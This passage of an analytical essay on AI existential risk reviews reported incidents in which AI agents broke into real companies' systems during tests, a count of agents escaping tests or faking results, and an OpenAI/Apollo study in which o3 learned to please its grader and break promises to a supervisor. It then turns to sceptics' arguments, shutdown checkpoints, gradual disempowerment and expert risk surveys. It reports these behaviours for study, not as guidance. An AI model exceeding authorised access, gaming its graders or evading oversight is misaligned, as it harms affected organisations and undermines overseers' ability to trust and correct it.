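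The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. A second suspected it, but concluded that everything was simulated after all. The newest stopped by itself. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It hoped that more advanced models might behave better, but admitted that three incidents were too few to show this.

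Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate should be far lower in ordinary use, where more safeguards apply, but companies run so many AI agents that even rare failures will happen. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. By the end of that month, METR had documented 44 cases of AI agents escaping from tests, faking results or otherwise acting against users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

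These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can do serious harm that nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence that control could be lost permanently, since people shut down the runs and repaired the systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the margin of safety is shrinking. Veiga reports that he warned in September that, without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could become able to seize the internet within six to twelve months.

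### Learning to please the grader

During training, a program called a grader often scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. When both lead to the same behaviour, developers can't tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a method for telling them apart.

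The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other the reverse was true. Each copy then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a coding task.

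| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it if the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. In 14 sets of coding tests, models from later in training also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more, for instance on code style. Their response to other people's preferences changed much less, so they had not just become better at following preferences in general. However, the trend varied in strength between tests, and nobody released these versions to the public. Safety training might have changed the result.

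If the finding holds for released models, it weakens the evidence from safety tests, because a model that aims for good grades will behave well whenever it predicts that it will be graded, leaving it unclear what it would do otherwise. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that punishing bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about what the grader rewards. The finding supports the claim that training can produce goals that developers did not intend. But a model that seeks approval does not necessarily seek power, and it might obey people for as long as they controlled its grades.

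### Why sceptics doubt a takeover

Several sceptics thought that language models would never become capable enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that "scaling is not enough", meaning that bigger models and more data would not produce general intelligence. In talks the following year he reasoned that a language model's errors must accumulate, since it writes one token at a time:

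probability that the whole answer is right = (1 − error rate)^(number of tokens)

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 300-token answer would be entirely right only 5% of the time. The formula assumes that any error ruins the answer and that the model cannot notice and fix its mistakes, but models now routinely do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest cyber test lasted more than 15 hours, which would be impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun described. He may still be right that AGI needs new ideas, but his argument is no longer much reassurance about what language models can do.

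The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more up-to-date version of this doubt in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics. In November, a month after he wrote, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Klainerman doubts that machines can invent new concepts such as calculus or evolution, because training always improves performance at something that people have already specified. He also compares self-improving AI to artificial life, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot make them sustain one another.

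This is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain of an intelligence explosion. But AI research could speed up a great deal even if people still supplied the new concepts. Carlsmith also says his argument emphasizes self-improvement and extremely rapid gains in capabilities less than other arguments do. And doing enormous damage doesn't require a discovery comparable to calculus, as hackers and dictators have shown.

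Other sceptics doubt that an AI would have a motive to take control. LeCun has argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that developers can build fixed guardrails into an AI system's objectives. But according to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI would not need a wish to dominate in order to seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Guardrails raise the King Midas problem again, because someone has to specify them correctly.

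Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". In the interview, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she called the danger very unlikely and speculative. Bengio replies to this kind of argument that understanding what people want is different from doing it. The promise-breaking experiment supports him, because o3 sometimes broke its promise even when its written reasoning mentioned the conflict. Mitchell could still be right about more advanced systems, since o3 is far from superintelligent, but she gave little reason to expect that greater intelligence would bring care for human values.

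Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, agreed in 2023 that companies were building systems they could not control very well. In an interview that CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he said this posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones. He was not very worried about extinction, at least for now, because the scenarios were "not that concrete". They are somewhat more concrete now that models have broken into real companies. But no incident has come close to showing how a machine would go from such break-ins to causing extinction, so this part of his objection remains strong.

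The best sceptical arguments concern what a hostile AI system would need from the physical world. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that people mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations on which AI depends. They expected a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need people, as people need plants for oxygen. They also denied that smarter species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants, for example, may have helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, by changing the atmosphere.

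Robots have improved, but nobody is close to automating everything from mines to chip factories, so AI still depends on people. This dependence is a better argument against extinction than against loss of control, because an AI system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive but no obvious reason to leave them free. People likewise depend on cattle and take care to preserve them, without giving them any say in how they are treated.

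Richards and colleagues also compared fear of AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation justifies a life of religious devotion. The comparison is a sound objection to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but Carlsmith's 5% is not tiny, so his critics have to show that his figures are too high.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They argued that people can keep control by ordinary means, with companies limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also doubted that anyone would hand great power to a system that misread its instructions as badly as the paper-clip maker does, because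 it would have failed at many small jobs first.

The July incidents give this view some support. OpenAI found that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have caught the activity more than a day before its models got into Hugging Face's systems. But it had not turned that monitoring on for these tests, and ordinary precautions don't help when they aren't used. A good record on small tasks is also weaker evidence if a model has learned to produce whatever its evaluators approve of. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest while people can see what their systems are doing and adoption is slow enough that people can learn from mistakes.

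### Human frailty and the chances to intervene

Some critics accept that AI could do enormous damage but think people would be to blame. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this view as the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can become an existential risk only through human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. Reducing those weaknesses would therefore reduce the risk, and societies have plenty of other reasons to do that. Critics who hold this view see little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

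The July incidents fit the first part of the argument well, since human mistakes left a connection open at one company and monitoring off at the other. But the conclusion does not follow, because engineers could only work out which mistakes mattered by studying how the models had behaved when they escaped. That kind of research would be unnecessary if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues add that if every bad decision counts as frailty, the argument amounts to advice to avoid bad decisions. People may also be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough, particularly if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

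The more promising Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep control of its resources, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI system was trying to exterminate them. By 2023 he too was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

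If each of the five checkpoints had an even chance of working and they were independent, at least one would work 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time. But a single cause could defeat them all. If there were a 20% chance of a race so intense that nobody stops at any checkpoint, the chance of all five failing would rise from about 3% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 22%. A system that could deceive everyone would have a similar effect. The argument therefore depends more on whether the checkpoints would fail together than on how many there are.

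Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than humans at nearly everything. Even a superintelligent system would need time to build factories, and less capable systems would probably come first and make visible mistakes.

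People would still have to understand what they saw. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised activity by a model in late May 2026, but the managers who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. The company uncovered the full extent of the activity only after an alert on July 19. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

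The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build a dangerous system. Swoboda and colleagues consider it the best one but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. As a historical reason for doubt, Bengio notes that physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 although some uncertainty remained about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. A serious incident seems to be more persuasive than the 2023 pause letter was, because in August 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped some training of its newest models while it improved security, though the pause applied only to OpenAI.

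## Whether gradual harms could add up to an existential one

Some researchers think AI could ruin humanity's prospects through accumulated harms that each look survivable, without any one turning point such as a takeover by AI systems or an engineered pandemic.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) named two kinds of existential risk from AI, decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or irreversibly damages humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions weaken a society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

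The idea that gradual harms could add up to an existential catastrophe is older than its name. In 2002 Bostrom described futures in which evolution slowly wears away humanity's core values, and Ord's dystopias include some that people drift into. But Ord also wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", and most of the debate about AI has focused on such moments.

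### How a weakened society could collapse

An electricity grid shows the basic mechanism. Suppose six power stations can each produce 100 units. If each is producing 80 and one fails, the other five have to produce 96 each, and the lights stay on. If each is producing 85 and one fails, the other five have to produce 102 each, so they overload and shut down, and the whole grid goes dark. Only one station failed in each case, but the second grid had less spare capacity.

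Kasirzadeh's main example applies this reasoning to a hypothetical 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices. People in democracies as well as dictatorships censor themselves because software might be monitoring them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. These problems also make each other harder to solve. For example, a universal basic income would help the unemployed, but companies have become powerful enough to resist the taxes that would pay for it.

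In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in the example is a blackout across three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one. This weakens the example because it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute.

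### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss that needs no shock and could happen during an economic boom. They give two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. This second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

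Most income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so businesses mostly produce what ordinary people want. If AI takes over most work, wages shrink and businesses produce for whoever has the money. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to faster rivals. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate those jobs.

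Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, praises this part of the argument. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but that constraint would disappear if nobody needed human labour. AI systems could also keep an idea going by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which readily imitate Sydney. The harm was small, but nobody had planned for the character to spread.

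The state is the third case. AI could free a dictator from relying on human soldiers and police, but the risk Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require one. Elected governments might automate their offices, courts and security forces because the software is cheaper and more consistent, or because rival countries are doing the same.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because people could gradually lose power even if no system sought it and each did exactly what its owner asked. They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

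David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubted in an interview with Wilbin that owning shares in the machines would protect people. He compared shareholders to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats lost their power but still lived very well.

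### From wages to political influence

Taxes link jobs to political power. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of income from capital, and that output without AI is 100. The middle row of the table uses the extreme 2030 scenario from Anthropic's economists, and the last row is an invented case in which machines do nearly everything.

| Situation | Output | Labour's share | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Wages' part of tax revenue |
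|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Extreme scenario for 2030 | 132 | 45% | 18 | 14.5 | 55% |
| Nearly all work automated | 300 | 5% | 4.5 | 57 | 7% |

In the last row the government has more than twice as much money as in the first, but hardly any of it depends on workers. A general strike, which would once have cost the government most of its revenue, would now cost it little. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A state that needs neither has less to lose by withdrawing those rights. Their closest real example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of its citizens.

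Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would only move the problem, because people who live on state payments would depend heavily on the state and have no economic leverage over it.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people's political influence depends on the taxes they pay. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still among the most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote, so voting clearly counts for something by itself. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among younger voters who expect to grow old, so neither case shows what would happen in a state that needed nobody. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that votes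 might lose their force because each decision that bypasses people leaves them with less expertise and standing to challenge the next, until they have little more than formal authority.

The table also shows that the change would have to go a long way, since even in the extreme scenario more than half of the revenue still comes from wages.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They used Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a great-power war, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

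They traced several such routes from AI that already existed or was close to release. Software that recommends posts can spread false claims about vaccines, so fewer people might accept a vaccine in a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19. Rivalry over AI can raise tension between nuclear powers, distract governments from other dangers, and tempt developers to neglect safety on the way to AGI. Surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power. They tentatively ranked tension between states as more important to study than surveillance of citizens, because it affected five of the six sources of risk they considered and surveillance affected only one.

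Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put no numbers on how much AI affects other existential risks. If those risks totaled 3% and AI raised each by a fifth, the total would rise by 0.6 percentage points without any AI system attacking anyone. If AI lowered each by a fifth, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, the total would fall by the same amount. They deliberately left out most of AI's benefits, so their work cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the total. Some of the routes they describe from AI to existential risk are also very minor. For example, they cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the world emits more than 100 million times as much in a year.

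### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People fight back against technology that harms them. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers might reduce the harm there, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely. Fear of advanced AI could even change how it develops before anyone builds it, a possibility Jedlička calls the "social singularity".

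Recent events support this, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and some politicians have begun to respond. But Jedlička overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check. They conclude that these systems can make each other worse as easily as better. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs. Countries that hold back on AI may also fall behind others.

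Resistance can also fail, as the Luddites' did. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, riots are part of the collapse, and Jedlička grants that a crushed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Past recoveries are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people know the most about societies that survived.

Another objection is that slow harms are visible, so people have time to correct them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) replies that such harms attract less attention than a single disaster because they can build up through repeated use without any one event clearly breaking a rule. For example, a harm spread thinly over millions of conversations would never reach the single-incident threshold in California's SB 53. Relative disempowerment might look like success, with fast growth, less crime and better public services.

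Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the change, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. This would help but may not be enough. Carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising even though scientists have measured it continuously since 1958.

Some critics think that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask whether they were losing control. Following the advice would not necessarily be a loss of control in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Disempowerment depends on whether the user ends up with, for example, a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. But an honest adviser might answer that the government needs radical reform, which no user could bring about alone.

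### Permanence and the limits of the category

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A temporary loss of influence is not an existential catastrophe. Delegation alone does not meet the paper's test either, because people often hand decisions to doctors and civil servants and can usually take them back.

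Kasirzadeh does not show that the collapse she describes would be permanent. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. This connectedness explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would last. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but passed its previous level the following year.

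Kulveit and colleagues come closer to showing that the harm would be permanent, because they explain what would block a recovery. Strikes achieve nothing if nobody needs workers, automated police could stop a revolt before it grew, and voters can't repair laws they no longer understand. But these barriers become insurmountable only once machines can do nearly all work, including physical work. Until then people could still change direction, and Kulveit and colleagues believe it is currently possible to intervene. The case for permanence is therefore much stronger for the end of the process than for any stage societies have reached.

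The category of existential risk could also become too broad to help anyone set priorities, because almost any harm weakens society a little and could therefore count as part of such a risk. Kasirzadeh limits her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, but leaves the threshold to later research. One workable rule would be to weigh each harm by how much it damages people's ability to notice and correct other harms. Faked evidence that courts cannot detect would count heavily. A biased hiring program can seriously harm applicants, but it would count for much less as long as they can sue and legislators can ban it.

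### Common ground between the two camps

In a 2023 CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, one of the critics who disowned the pause letter, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is a mistake. Gebru and her colleagues had complained about synthetic media, automated surveillance and the concentration of power, all of which help cause the collapse in the 2040 scenario. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the same distinction to argue that philosophers have considered too narrow a range of ways an existential threat could arise.

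If the two kinds of harm are connected, some of the same policies should reduce both. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight for the most advanced systems and separate bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers that build up across many banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that reducing the risk of gradual loss of control would depend largely on managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

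People will still disagree about how to divide a budget, because someone who expects a takeover within ten years will put alignment research ahead of better courts and labour laws, and someone who considers one impossible will not.

The two camps may also disagree about blame, which Gebru and colleagues put on the companies. Grey and Segerie write that in systemic risks, so many actors share responsibility that the usual ways of holding people accountable become inadequate. Companies might welcome that view, but even in Kulveit and colleagues' account, particular people take many of the steps, such as lobbying against a tax on AI profits or automating a police force, and voters and courts can hold them responsible now.

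## How likely experts think it is, and why they disagree

Experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster range from well under 1% to 70%. Some are for an accident that kills 50 people and others are for human extinction, and they cover periods ranging from five years to the whole future, but people often treat them as competing estimates of the same risk.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

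The best-known figure, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They had about 18,500 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. They described the subject vaguely in the invitation and offered a $50 reward, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the dangers.

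Many participants received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
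| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second median is too high to be consistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so calling the 5% a chance of extinction is slightly wrong.

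When Grace and colleagues asked these researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But almost half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The wording does affect the answers, but the respondents do not seem to be campaigners. Only about 10% had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and 55% believed that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding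 the research.

### Why so few researchers name extinction as their main worry

A larger survey suggests that existential risk is the main worry for few AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 replies from people who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

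O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London criticised the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They thought that asking for probabilities hid how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions were. In their own survey, respondents were mostly positive about AI, and only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the 3% is the share of people most worried about extinction and the 5% is the median estimate of its probability. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of fake news is almost certain could reasonably name fake news as the main worry. If everyone thought this way, nobody in the London survey would be most worried about extinction, but the median in the other survey would still be 5%.

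The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Karanam lists all the categories in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and several are closely related. Existential risk accounts for 3.4% of answers, alignment and control for 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together they make up 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. This total is an upper limit because some answers fell into more than one category, and someone worried about alignment isn't necessarily worried about extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", but still concludes that most researchers care more about how people use AI today.

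Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 survey, in which 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 7 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. Part of the difference could come from the wording, because someone can want the leading companies to slow down without wanting the whole field to.

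### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about catastrophe and extinction separately. Participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who have a track record of accurately forecasting short-term world events. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds, but this barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

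The same institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The survey used the same 10% threshold but asked people to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

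| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular future, so neither is a forecast. Someone who accepts the figures for 2100 and considers the two futures equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. If the chance of rapid progress is one in four, the risk falls to 4%.

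The panel gave far higher figures for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A plane crash could kill enough people to count, so these percentages are very weak evidence about the risk of civilisation ending.

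*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a threshold between these two. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They judged that, without further precautions, 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, and all 24 were at least 5% likely to. With practical precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

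"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds differ greatly in severity, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and a bad financial shock can cost that much without killing anybody. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack with a self-improving model could belong to several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%, but if all 18 referred to the same event, it would be only 10%.

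People who work on preventing AI disasters give the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers at a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered less than 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. One participant put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

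The table compares these results. The 2026 panel's figures are ordered from slow to rapid progress, except for the 62%, which was estimated without assuming either.

| Who answered, and by when | Smaller disaster | More than 10% of people die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2100 | not asked | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2100 | not asked | 12% | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 | 62% | 1–5% | not reported |
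| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2100 | not reported | 2–10% | not reported |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2030 | over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | not asked | not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5%, with disempowerment |
| AI safety leaders, 2100 | not asked | not asked | 25%, with disempowerment |

### Personal estimates

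Reporters often ask well-known researchers for their p(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or something comparable. Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later Evan Hubinger gave a p(doom) of more than 10% within a decade, which Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

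Hubinger's 10% is more alarming than Hinton's 10% to 20% because it covers a period a third as long. If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's figure means 3.5% to 7% per decade, while Hubinger's 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. That assumption is doubtful, since Hubinger may expect most of the danger to come in the next few years, after which humanity would either be dead or have learned to control AI. Amodei's 25% is the hardest to compare with the other estimates because it is the chance of things going really badly, which could happen in many ways that leave most people alive.

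Some warnings include no probability. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Two months later, he thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. This timeline is unusually specific, but one reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%.

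### How much of the gap is real disagreement

The tournament and the 2026 panel show how much the answer changes when only one part of the question changes.

| What changes | The two answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Tournament AI experts, 2100: catastrophe 12%, extinction 3% | 4 |
| Time | Panel experts, rapid progress: 10% by 2100, 1% by 2030 | 10 |
| Assumed speed of AI progress | Panel experts, 2100: rapid 10%, slow 2% | 5 |
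| Who answers | Extinction by 2100: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | 8 |

Only the last row shows a disagreement between groups. If the first two ratios both hold at once, one expert could consistently give a probability of catastrophe by 2100 that is 40 times their probability of extinction by 2030. If a newspaper printed both figures, they would seem to come from two experts who disagree.

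The eightfold gap in the last row is large, though, and the safety leaders' median is about 65 times the superforecasters'. Including disempowerment raises the leaders' answers, perhaps by a lot, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference, and people who know the subject well do disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Why experts disagree

One possible reason experts disagree is that many do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks: AI as a controllable tool, and AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the participants, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar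 with concepts like this one.

Teaching people the concepts would not necessarily worry them. Those who were already worried may have been more likely to learn the concepts, just as people who are afraid of flying may know more than most about plane crashes. The same problem applies to the 2023 survey, in which researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Field's result does weaken one argument for complacency, that most AI experts have considered the case for a takeover and rejected it, because many of them have apparently never heard of one of its main steps.

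Some people still disagree after weeks of reading each other's arguments, and ignorance cannot explain that. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this kind of disagreement in the two groups mentioned earlier, whose estimates for 2100 differed 250-fold. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Their estimates hardly changed, and the final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

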